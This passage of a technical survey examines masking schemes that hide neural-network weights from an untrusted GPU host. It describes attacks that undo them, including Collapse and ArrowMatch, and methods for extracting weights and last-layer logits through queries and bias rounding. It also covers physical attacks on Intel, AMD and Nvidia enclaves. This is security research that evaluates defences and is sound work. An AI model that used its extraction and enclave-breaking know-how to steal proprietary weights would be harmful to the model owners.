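As of December 2026, nobody outside the two teams appears to have published an attack on Amulet or ConvShatter, or any other test of their security. Huang and colleagues describe ConvShatter in their July 2026 survey but don't report testing it. The attacks that Liu and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues published in August and September don't cover either scheme. ArrowCloak had been public for about a year when Liu and colleagues broke it. Amulet and ConvShatter are about that old now, so the lack of a published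 attack is weak evidence that they are secure.

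## What the schemes share and where they differ

The table compares the nine main schemes covered so far. In an entry such as "1.67 of 1.70", the first number is the surrogates' average accuracy as a multiple of the black-box baseline, and the second is the white-box baseline on the same scale.

| Scheme | What the host holds | What the masks cover | Reused secrets | Proof | Strongest published attack | Main cost |
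|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slalom | Original weights | Input of every linear layer | None in the masks | Activations stay secret | None needed, since the host has the weights | Preparing correction terms |
| ShadowNet | Scaled and shuffled filters, plus the random filters that cover them | Activations between layers | Disguise on the filters | Holds only if the attacker has no idea which weights are likely | ArrowMatch, 1.67 of 1.70 | 61–221% more time per image |
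| GroupCover | Filters mixed within groups | Activations between layers | Mixing weights for each group | None known | Matching and retraining, 1.14 of 2.60 | Unmixing in the TEE |
| TEESlice | Public model | Activations between layers | None in the masks | Activations stay secret | Training on the model's answers, 1.23 of 4.28 | Retraining the model and preparing correction terms |
| SLIP | Weak components of split matrices, and other matrices whole | Inputs of split layers | The split | Messages reveal nothing if every layer after the first has a mask; safety of the split is an assumption | Designers' attempt to repair Phi-2, which failed | Preparing correction terms |
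| TransLinkGuard | Shuffled weights | Input of one matrix per layer | Secret orders and, in one reconstruction, a stored set of masks | None for the weights | Exact recovery of the reconstruction; otherwise ArrowMatch, 1.68 of 1.70 | Preparing correction terms |
| ArrowCloak | Scaled and shuffled vectors, each with a multiple of one secret vector added | Activations between layers | The secret vector, throughout a layer | Claimed link to Learning with Errors, which fails | ArrowRevelio, at least 99.92% of vectors matched | Preparing correction terms |
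| Amulet | Thoroughly mixed weights | Network's input, with secret mixing after that | Mixing matrices | Claimed, but doesn't cover the scheme as built | None | 2.8–4.8 times the unprotected running time |
| ConvShatter | Altered filters, shared filters and decoys | Activations between layers | One mixture per layer, and possibly the mask | None | Designers' own tests, 0.56 of 2.60 | 27–31% lower throughput |

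*SLIM* argues that schemes with security guarantees are slow and fast ones are insecure, and the table mostly supports this. SLIP has the soundest proof about its messages but needs a lot of preparation, while attackers have undone most of the disguises that a TEE can remove quickly. TEESlice avoids the tradeoff because its host receives nothing private. Amulet could be an exception if its security holds up.

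### Four operations behind seven schemes

Many of the disguises that attackers have undone are closely related. In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues showed that the weight transformations in seven schemes were combinations of four simple operations. The seven are NNSplitter, Magnitude, LoRO, TransLinkGuard, Soter, TSQP and ArrowCloak. Their formula for what the host receives is

W̃ = (W + S + L)DΠ

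Here W is the original weight matrix, written so that each column is one weight vector (earlier sections used rows). The other symbols are:

- S, a sparse mask, which is a matrix of mostly zeros. Adding it changes a few weights and leaves the rest alone.
- L, a low-rank mask. Adding it gives every weight vector some mixture of the same few secret vectors.
- D, a scaling, which multiplies each weight vector by its own secret number.
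- Π, a permutation, which shuffles the vectors.

The next table applies all four to the weight vectors from the earlier examples, (2, 3) and (1, 4).

| Operation | What the owner does | Vectors afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| S | Adds 5 to the last weight | (2, 3) and (1, 9) |
| L | Adds 2 and 3 times the secret vector (1, 1) | (4, 5) and (4, 12) |
| D | Multiplies the vectors by 2 and 3 | (8, 10) and (12, 36) |
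| Π | Swaps the vectors | (12, 36) and (8, 10) |

For the activation (1, 2), left unmasked here for simplicity, the host returns 84 and 28. The TEE swaps these back and divides by 2 and 3 to get 14 and 28. The dot product of the secret vector (1, 1) with this activation is 3, so the TEE subtracts 2·3 from the first number and 3·3 from the second, leaving 8 and 19. Finally, it subtracts 5·2 from 19 to remove the effect of the altered weight, which gives the true outputs, 8 and 9.

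Each of these steps takes far less arithmetic than the matrix multiplication itself. For one activation and a 768 by 768 matrix, the full product takes nearly 590,000 multiplications. Undoing the shuffle takes none, because the TEE only reorders numbers in memory. Undoing the scaling takes 768 divisions. Removing a low-rank mask of rank 2 takes about 3,000 multiplications, and removing a sparse mask takes one per altered weight, or about 5,900 if it alters 1% of them.

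These steps can still take a long time on a slow TEE. In Zhou and colleagues' prototype, the GPU took about 0.25 milliseconds to multiply 768 activations by a matrix of this size. Undoing a single operation took the TEE 0.9 milliseconds for scaling, 4.1 for shuffling, 5.9 for a rank-2 mask and 7.4 for a sparse mask. One block of BERT protected with ArrowCloak took 923 milliseconds, of which the GPU's arithmetic took only 6. The TEE ran Python code, so a more careful implementation would probably be much faster. Zhou and colleagues don't give a time for running the same block entirely inside the TEE, so it's unclear whether using the GPU saved any time.

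Zhou and colleagues proved that stacking more of these operations to gain security always leads back to the same formula. Two shuffles in a row amount to one shuffle, two scalings to one scaling, and a low-rank mask still has low rank after the owner scales and shuffles the vectors. They call the formula the "security boundary" of the four operations, which is a little misleading because the theorem establishes only that the formula includes every such combination. They tested how well the formula protects a model separately, by attacking it.

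### Masks on a few weights and masks on all of them

NNSplitter and Magnitude use only the sparse mask. *NNSplitter* (2023) is designed to change as few weights as possible, because a phone's TEE may have only about 10 MB of memory for trusted programs. If it changes 0.002% of the weights, the TEE would have to store the original values of about 2,200 of BERT-Base's 110 million weights. Magnitude replaces the largest 1%, or about 1.1 million weights in the same model. In both schemes, the host receives at least 99% of the private weights unchanged.

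*LoRO* (Xiong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) identified a statistical weakness in earlier schemes and exploited it with an attack that uses prior knowledge of the model. To fix the weakness, LoRO masks every weight. The mask is the product of two thin matrices, so it has a low rank and takes little computation to remove. Xiong and colleagues report that a model protected this way takes on average 1.49 times as long to run, compared with 112 times when everything runs in the TEE. LoRO needs no retraining and doesn't reduce accuracy.

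LoRO's mask changes every number in the matrix but, like ArrowCloak's, affects only a few directions. For example, a rank-2 mask on vectors of 768 numbers has no effect in 766 independent directions.

### Why a completely random mask doesn't help

The owner could hide the weight matrix W properly by adding a matrix R of independent random numbers. If the numbers are uniform modulo a prime and the addition is done modulo that prime, W + R is a one-time-pad encryption of W, and the host learns nothing about W from it.

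The host returns x(W + R), so the TEE has to subtract xR to remove the mask. R is as large as W and has no pattern that would make the multiplication easier, so computing xR takes the same 590,000 multiplications as computing xW. Using the host therefore saves the TEE no work.

The TEE can't do this work early, as it does with Slalom's correction terms, because xR depends on the activation.

Lightweight schemes give the mask a structure that makes it quick to remove, but attackers can look for that structure. Liu and colleagues' tests of ArrowCloak with higher-rank masks suggest that there is little room for a compromise between speed and security.

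Cohen and colleagues' theory supports the same conclusion, because their guarantee for low-rank masks weakens quickly as the attacker knows more. For a 768 by 768 matrix of numbers modulo 2^31 − 1, even with a mask of rank 767, their formula gives no guarantee once the attacker's prior knowledge exceeds about 0.08 bits per weight, out of 31. An attacker who has the public checkpoint from which a model was fine-tuned knows far more than that. The theory therefore gives no guarantee for such a model, though this doesn't prove that an attack exists.

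They also show that adding secret shuffles and scalings wouldn't help much. For uniformly random matrices, even arbitrary secret invertible transformations improve the best guarantee of this kind by at most a factor of two.

### What each operation leaves visible

Scaling and shuffling don't change the direction of a weight vector, which is why ArrowMatch worked. A sparse mask does change the direction, but usually only slightly. Doubling one weight in a vector of 768 equal weights turns the vector by about two degrees, roughly as much as fine-tuning turned the vectors that Wang and colleagues measured.

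A low-rank mask can rotate a vector much further, but it covers only a few directions. In a wide layer, this leaves nearly the whole vector visible.

Combining all four operations doesn't remove these weaknesses. Apart from the few secret directions that all the disguised vectors share, each disguised vector is still an altered copy of one original vector, and the attacker can compare it with the public checkpoint.

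### Why new keys can make things worse

Zhou and colleagues classify Soter, LoRO and ArrowCloak as schemes that change their secrets over time, and the other four as schemes that keep them fixed. They found that frequent changes can make a lightweight scheme easier to break, even though changing secret keys often is usually good security practice and several designers recommend it.

Each change of keys can expose something that the previous mask hid, because the weights underneath never change. Suppose one of the weight vectors is (1, 2, 1), and the owner's first mask affects only the third number. The host might receive (1, 2, 29). After a change of keys, the mask affects only the first number, and the host receives (14, 2, 1). Each version reveals the number that the other hides. Real masks don't line up with individual numbers, and the order and scale of the vectors also change, so comparing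 versions is much harder in practice.

New keys are only a problem when each mask hides part of the weights and leaves the rest visible. If the masks R₁ and R₂ were completely random, a host that subtracted W + R₁ from W + R₂ would get R₂ − R₁, which contains no information about the weights W.

Keeping the same keys doesn't solve the problem, since Liu and colleagues recovered models protected by ArrowCloak from a single version. Changing every secret at once might not help either. In their main tests, Zhou and colleagues kept the sparse mask the same and changed the other three operations. They also describe an attack for when all four change, but they don't report testing it.

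### How much the Collapse attack recovered

Zhou and colleagues call their attack Collapse. They assume the attacker is a host that follows the protocol but keeps every version of the disguised weights it receives. The host also has the public checkpoint and can use the model's answers to label a small amount of data, no more than 1% of the original training set.

The tests used four models: BERT-Base and the vision transformer ViT-Base, with around 100 million weights each, and two versions of the language model Qwen2.5, with about 0.5 and 1.5 billion. ViT-Base classified the photographs in CIFAR-100. BERT-Base and both Qwen2.5 models classified film reviews (SST-2), judged whether one sentence followed from another (MNLI), and judged whether a sentence contained the answer to a question (QNLI). This gave ten combinations of model and task.

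The table gives the surrogates' average accuracy. The third column shows accuracy when the attacker starts from the disguised weights without trying to remove the disguise.

| Scheme | Operations | Disguised weights unchanged | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNSplitter | S | 39.61% | 90.54% |
| LoRO | L | 41.07% | 90.63% |
| TSQP | D | 40.46% | 90.53% |
| TransLinkGuard | Π | 41.04% | 90.59% |
| ArrowCloak | L, D and Π | 40.97% | 90.33% |
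| Full formula | S, L, D and Π | 39.69% | 89.97% |

The white-box baseline, with no protection, was 91.11%, and the black-box baseline was 62.51%. The full formula closed only about 4% of the gap between them. Combining all four operations was barely better than using one.

In three runs with BERT on MNLI, the attack recovered the secret order of the vectors perfectly and found about 99% of the weights that the sparse mask had changed. So the high accuracy didn't come mainly from retraining the model on the attacker's own data.

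Zhou and colleagues applied each scheme's weight transformation to the models but didn't attack complete systems running on a device. They ran each combination in the accuracy table only once. They didn't attack Magnitude or Soter in this study, although both schemes fit the paper's formula. The attack needs the public checkpoint, so the results don't cover models that a developer trained from scratch and never released.

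The black-box baseline also looks low. With one percent of SST-2, about 670 labelled reviews, the larger Qwen model reached only 69.53% on a task with two possible answers. A better training method would probably score well above that, which would leave the schemes less to protect. But this wouldn't change the main finding that the Collapse surrogates were almost as good as ones built from fully exposed weights.

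For ArrowCloak, the study mostly confirms what Liu and colleagues had found a month earlier with less information. Its main contribution is showing that the other schemes have the same underlying weakness, so designers should expect another mixture of these four operations to fail too.

### Blending the vectors in pairs

As a fix, Zhou and colleagues propose adding an operation that blends weight vectors, so that each vector the host receives is a combination of two private ones. For example, the owner could replace (2, 3) and (1, 4) with their sum, (3, 7), and with twice the first plus three times the second, (7, 18). For the activation (1, 2), the host returns 17 and 43. The TEE recovers the first output as 3·17 − 43 = 8 and the second as 43 − 2·17 = 9.

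This is similar to GroupCover with groups of two. Because the groups are so small, undoing the blend takes only a couple of multiplications per output number. Zhou and colleagues also blend the rows of the matrix in the same way, and the TEE adjusts the activation to match before sending it. The full version is

W̃ = M_X⁻¹(W + S + L)M_W

where M_W blends the columns and M_X⁻¹ blends the rows. Both matrices consist mostly of zeros. The TEE multiplies the activation by M_X, which cancels M_X⁻¹, and removes M_W from the host's answer.

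Against this defence, the Collapse surrogates averaged 62.23%, compared with 89.67% against the best earlier scheme for each combination of model and task. Both averages exclude one of the ten combinations, BERT on QNLI. Protecting one BERT block took 903 milliseconds, slightly less than with ArrowCloak.

On average, the surrogates did no better than the black-box baseline, at 1.00 times its accuracy. ViT surrogates reached 0.78 times the baseline, while those for the smaller Qwen model on SST-2 reached 1.31 times. An attacker who built a surrogate both ways and kept the better one each time would have averaged about 65.6%, compared with a black-box average of 62.4% on the same nine combinations. The disguised weights may therefore have helped in some cases, although the difference is small enough to be noise.

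More seriously, Zhou and colleagues tested the defence only against the existing version of Collapse, without adapting the attack to the defence. They acknowledge this and don't claim that the defence is secure in general. Given what happened to ArrowCloak, relying on the new defence would be unwise until other researchers have tried to break it.

### Masks and weight transformations fail separately

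Some of the attacks covered so far exploit mistakes in how the TEE makes the masks for activations, and others exploit mistakes in how the owner changes the weights. A scheme has to avoid both, because fixing one doesn't fix the other.

Masks on activations have failed when designers took shortcuts to avoid computing fresh correction terms. The clearest case is the small stored set that Saini and colleagues broke. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) reports another, in which one version of Carnival, the faster follow-up to Slalom, can reveal linear information about the user's input, such as a weighted sum of its numbers. It also notes that Slalom checks the GPU's answers with secret numbers, some of which it reuses, and that these can leak as queries accumulate. None of this undermines the basic method of using fresh masks.

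Maverick may also offer a way to reduce the computation that masking requires. It starts with a public collection of vectors, larger than the number of entries in a mask, and multiplies each vector by W in advance. To make a mask, the trusted side secretly picks a few of these vectors and adds up random multiples of them. It then combines the matching products in the same way to get the correction term.

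This resembles the stored set in TransLinkGuard's reconstruction, but the masks aren't confined to a small space, because the collection is large enough to cover every direction. Telling them apart from uniform masks would require solving a form of learning parity with noise, a problem cryptographers believe is hard. For a 16,384 by 16,384 matrix, the trusted side's work during a request, including checking the host's answer, took 7.3 milliseconds, compared with 135 milliseconds for doing the multiplication itself.

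Maverick's method is close to the kind of new cryptography that Saini and colleagues said might be necessary, but it protects a user's prompt when the model is public and doesn't hide the weights. The prepared products take up more space than the weight matrix, so the method seems better suited to a trusted GPU in a data centre than to the small TEE in a phone.

Weight transformations have failed because they left some pattern in the weights that fresh masks on the activations can't hide. One possible solution is a mask on the weights that takes little computation to remove but is hard to distinguish from random numbers. *MOSAIC* is an attempt at something like this. According to Merbaum and colleagues, it hides both the weights and the user's input, and its security relies on Learning with Errors and learning parity with noise. It doesn't check the host's answers. It is designed for a trusted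 GPU that sends work to untrusted ones. On the 72-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5, the trusted side takes 43 milliseconds per token. The design could suit a data centre with a few trusted GPUs and many ordinary ones, but not a phone.

TransLinkGuard can fail in two ways. An attacker can exploit its stored set of masks, but using fresh masks prevents this. If the model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, the ArrowMatch and Collapse attacks work even with fresh masks.

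## What stays exposed when the masking works

Even with fresh masks and an unbreakable weight transformation, the host can see roughly how the model is built and can usually read its outputs. It can also attack the TEE, which the masking schemes assume is secure.

### The architecture and the answers

The host does the large multiplications, so it needs the size of each matrix and the order in which to use them. This reveals the number of layers and their widths, although ShadowNet and ConvShatter obscure the widths by adding filters. Most designers assume that the attacker knows the architecture. That seems sensible, since Huang and colleagues describe attacks that inferred a model's architecture from a phone's power consumption or cache use.

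The model's answers have to reach the user, who is often the person the owner is hiding the weights from. The owner can still limit how much each answer contains. For instance, the TEE can return a label without confidence scores, or a chatbot's next word without the scores of the other candidate words.

An attacker can use the model's answers to recover its weights or to train a new model that behaves similarly. Recovering the weights has worked on small networks and on one layer of some large ones. Training an imitation works on models of any size, but the copy is imperfect.

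### Recovering the weights of small networks

Most research on recovery concerns small networks with ReLU steps and fully connected layers, in which every neuron takes every number from the previous layer as input. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(2x₁ + 3x₂ − 8). Its output is 0 on one side of the line 2x₁ + 3x₂ = 8 and rises steadily on the other, so the network's answer changes slope at that line. The line's angle depends on the ratio of the two weights, so the answers contain information about the weights.

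The line where a neuron switches doesn't show how large its weights are, but this doesn't matter because doubling the neuron's weights and bias and halving the weights applied to its output leaves the network's answers unchanged. The line also doesn't show on which side the neuron is active, since ReLU(2x₁ + 3x₂ − 8) and ReLU(−2x₁ − 3x₂ + 8) switch at the same place. The side does affect the network's answers, and finding it has been one of the harder parts of the problem.

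In 2020, Nicholas Carlini and two colleagues used roughly 3 million queries to recover a digit classifier with about 100,000 parameters (weights and other learned numbers). Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023) reported in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* a successful attack on an image classifier with eight hidden layers and 1.2 million parameters. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Navigating the Deep* that this attack recovered only the signs and assumed that the attacker already had the sizes of the weights from the 2020 method, which in practice failed beyond the third layer.

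Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues carried out the whole attack on networks with eight hidden layers but only eight neurons in each. They recovered almost all the weights, and the copy's outputs were within 0.036% of the original's on 73% of the input space.

Two papers from September 2026 removed assumptions that had made such attacks look unrealistic. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) recovered the architecture along with the weights, so hiding the architecture would not have protected the networks they attacked. Their largest reported example, a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, took 8 to 14 million queries and between 44 minutes and two and a half hours.

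The attacker in that study saw the network's raw numerical outputs. The attack in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) needed only the final label. It copied networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, trained on images of digits and clothing. An earlier label-only demonstration had used a network with artificially constructed weights. The copies in the 2026 paper agreed with the originals on over 98% of test inputs, but those inputs were random noise, so the figure doesn't directly measure how well the copies classify pictures.

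These results show that returning only labels doesn't rule out recovering the weights, but the attacks are far from practical against a large model. Even the faster method from Shen and colleagues took about 150 queries for each of the roughly 55,000 weights in the digit classifier they attacked. At that rate, recovering a model with 8 billion weights would take over a trillion queries. The methods also assume that the attacker can input any numbers, whereas a language model normally accepts only tokens. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) begins to extend the theory to transformers, but in a simplified setting that it describes as having no immediate implications.

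### Recovering the last layer of a language model

The last layer of a language model is easier to recover than the others. It turns the final activation into logits, which are scores for every token the model could produce next. The vocabulary is usually much larger than the activation. GPT-2 Small, for example, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens but only 768 numbers in its final activation.

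The model's output scores (logits) lie in a low-dimensional subspace, as do masks built from a small stored set. In GPT-2 Small, the lists of scores span at most 768 dimensions however many prompts the attacker tries, so their rank reveals the model's width.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed that queries to a commercial service can reveal part of a model's weights. For less than $20, they recovered the entire last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, apart from an ambiguity that doesn't affect the outputs. They also found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost under $2,000 in queries.

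Nobody had extracted precise information of this kind from such models before, but it covered only a small part of each. In LLaMA-3 8B, the last layer holds about 525 million weights, or 6.5% of the total. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026), which analyses why the attack works, still treats copying an entire multi-billion-parameter model through queries as unrealistic.

One proposed defence hides the model's width by changing the logits slightly before using them. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) does this by adapting methods for marking AI-generated text.

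Even completely hidden scores may leak if users can adjust them. Some services let a user add a number called a bias to the scores of chosen tokens, which makes those tokens more or less likely. Researchers already knew that this could reveal the differences between scores. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (October 2026) reports that it can also reveal the original scores, because the rounding when a bias is added depends on how large they are. For a pair of positive 32-bit scores within a known range, this took at most 52 queries. The method worked on 11 public models. An owner can close this leak by not offering adjustable biases.

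### Imitating a model by training on its answers

An attacker can imitate a model without knowing anything about its weights or architecture. They collect questions and the model's answers, then train another model on them. In 2023, for example, researchers at Stanford collected 52,000 answers from an OpenAI model, published them as the Alpaca dataset and trained a small LLaMA model to respond similarly.

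Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues distinguish a copy that does well on the same task from one that gives the same outputs on every input. They cite earlier arguments that training on a model's answers is poorly suited to producing the second kind. A copy trained this way may do well on the questions it was trained on and fail on others, while an attacker who recovers the weights gets all of the model's abilities, including any the attacker never thought to test.

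The black-box baseline measures this threat, and SLIP explicitly excludes it. The published baselines allow the attacker few queries, but a host that runs the model every day could collect far more answers. At the 18 tokens per second that Saini and colleagues measured for LLaMA-3 8B with stored masks, a machine running for 30 days would produce about 47 million tokens.

A cloud service can watch for customers who send suspiciously many queries, but an owner whose model runs on someone else's machine can't see the queries unless the TEE counts or reports them. TransLinkGuard lets the owner refuse requests, but none of the schemes can distinguish heavy legitimate use from queries meant to train a copy.

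### When someone breaks the TEE

The TEE holds all the masks, shuffle orders and other secrets, so a host that can read the TEE's memory can undo the disguise, however good it is. A host that can forge an attestation, the TEE's signed statement of what code it is running, can do the same, because the owner would accept the forgery and send the secrets to an unprotected machine.

In September and October 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on the TEEs in server processors.

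| Attack | TEEs affected | What the researchers obtained | Cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | Access to protected memory | Under €50 |
| WireTap | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Key for signing attestations | Under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Key for signing attestations on Intel; signing keys from inside a protected virtual machine on AMD | Under $1,000 |

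All three attacks require physical access to the server. According to KU Leuven, whose researchers developed Battering RAM with colleagues in Britain, a data centre maintenance worker could carry it out without leaving a trace. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that WireTap used second-hand electronics.

*TEE.fail* is the most important of the three because it works on newer machines. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted an attestation key from a fully updated Intel server that Intel's own system rated as fully trusted. They also passed off an Nvidia GPU's attestation from another computer as their own and ran GPU programs without any TEE protection. Nvidia's confidential computing relies on the processor's TEE as well as the GPU's, so breaking the processor's TEE undermined the GPU's. Earlier work had put the cost of equipment for this kind of attack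 at about $170,000.

The manufacturers don't regard these attacks as faults they need to fix. In a notice also called *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeated that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. AMD also called them out of scope in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and said it planned no mitigations. Nvidia acknowledged the problem after the researchers reported it in June 2025, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*. Chuang and colleagues say a software update can't change how Intel's existing processors encrypt memory.

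This position is reasonable for a cloud customer who trusts the data centre's staff and worries about hackers, but it is a serious problem for a company that puts its weights on a customer's server, since the customer owns the hardware and can open the case. Chuang and colleagues recommend checking that a machine is in a physically secure place, but that doesn't help when the company wants to keep its weights from the person in charge of that place.

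The attacks don't apply equally to every masking scheme. SLIP can keep its secrets on the owner's server, where the host can't reach them. Researchers tested several of the schemes on the desktop version of SGX. Chuang and colleagues consider its memory protection better in this respect, but Intel has since dropped SGX from its desktop and laptop processors. None of the three attacks targeted phones.

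Some attacks don't require physical access. Tom's Hardware reports that Fabricked, published in 2026, lets a malicious cloud host read and change the memory of virtual machines protected by AMD's SEV-SNP and forge their attestations, with a 100% success rate. The security blog Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 attack called HyperTheft that extracted model weights by observing encrypted data. A TEE still keeps out most people, but owners of very valuable weights can't count on it to stop a skilled host indefinitely.

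### Alternatives to masking

If the owner has to trust a TEE anyway, it is simpler to run the entire model in one. The host then has no disguised weights to study or masked activations to collect. This was too slow to be practical in 2018, but speed is much less of a problem now.

In data centres, the main alternative is a GPU with a built-in TEE. Liu and colleagues, who broke ArrowCloak, wrote in August 2026 that much of the hardware in use still lacked such GPUs, and that mature support was largely limited to recent Nvidia server models. But cloud customers can rent these GPUs. According to Unmitigated Risk, Nvidia's H100 shipped with a built-in TEE in 2023, and Google announced a service based on it in May 2025.

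On phones, the most promising alternative is TZ-LLM, which runs a whole language model inside ARM's TrustZone. TrustZone normally has far too little memory for this, so TZ-LLM expands the protected memory when the model needs it and loads the weights during the computation. It also gives the TEE a small driver of its own, so it can use the phone's AI chip directly. Huang and colleagues report that, compared with an unprotected model, TZ-LLM adds 5.2% to 28.3% to the wait for the first token and 1.3% to 4.9% to the time for later ones.

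Homomorphic encryption would let the host run the network without a TEE or masks. It allows a computer to add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. For example, the host can multiply encryptions of 2 and 3 to get an encryption of 6 without learning any of the three numbers. The owner could therefore encrypt the weights and let the host do all the arithmetic.

The host would end up with an encrypted answer, and somebody with the key would have to decrypt it. The host can't have that key, because it would also unlock the weights. Nonlinear steps such as ReLU are awkward too, since they aren't made up of additions and multiplications, and designers usually have to approximate them. The greatest drawback is speed. Homomorphic encryption is typically thousands of times slower than ordinary arithmetic, which rules it out for a large chatbot. (It is different from the program obfuscation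 that Jain and colleagues dismiss as impractical, which would produce readable answers without a key.)

The table compares the options. The slowdowns come from different models and machines, so only large differences between them mean much.

| Approach | What the weights' secrecy depends on | Slowdown compared with no protection | Availability in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking with a TEE and an ordinary GPU | The TEE, the masks and the weight transformation | 61–221% for ShadowNet; 180–380% for Amulet | Research prototypes |
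| GPU with a built-in TEE | The TEEs in the GPU and the processor | 1–20% in most tests; 30–40% for a B200 on stock software | Recent Nvidia server GPUs |
| Whole model in a phone's TEE (TZ-LLM) | The phone's TEE | 5–28% for the first token; 1–5% for later ones | Research prototype |
| Homomorphic encryption | The encryption and whoever has the key | Typically thousands of times slower | Software libraries, practical only for small models |

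Where a suitable GPU is available, it is faster and more secure than masking. TZ-LLM also looks better than masking, but app developers can't add it on their own because it requires changes to the phone's protected software. That leaves masking for machines with a small TEE and an ordinary GPU, and for arrangements like SLIP's, where the trusted part is somewhere else.

All four approaches leave the model's answers exposed to imitation once the user can read them.

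### What companies use

In the best evidence on phones, a July 2026 survey, Huang and colleagues conclude that no widely adopted system yet lets developers run models in a phone's TEE without special effort. Such a system would have to work with many model formats, software frameworks and AI chips, and each phone maker controls its own protected software.

The survey also suggests that many apps do little to hide their models. It describes THEMIS, a tool that adds a hidden ownership mark to a model inside a finished app, which requires extracting the model and building a version that can be changed. THEMIS succeeded on 327 of 403 AI apps from Google Play, or 81%. It failed on apps that had measures against repackaging or decrypted their models by unfamiliar methods, so some developers do protect their models, but apparently by conventional means.

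Some apps have no secret weights to protect because they use a publicly available model unchanged. Anyone can download the weights of Google's Gemma 4, which Huang and colleagues cite as an example of the capable models that now run on phones. A fine-tuned version might still be worth protecting.

Huang and colleagues cover ShadowNet, TSQP, TEESlice, TensorShield, GroupCover, ArrowCloak and ConvShatter only as research, and name no product that uses any of them. As of December 2026, no company is publicly known to use a masking scheme commercially to protect its weights. A company might do so without announcing it, but the published schemes would first need a good deal of engineering, since several of their designers never timed a complete system on real hardware.
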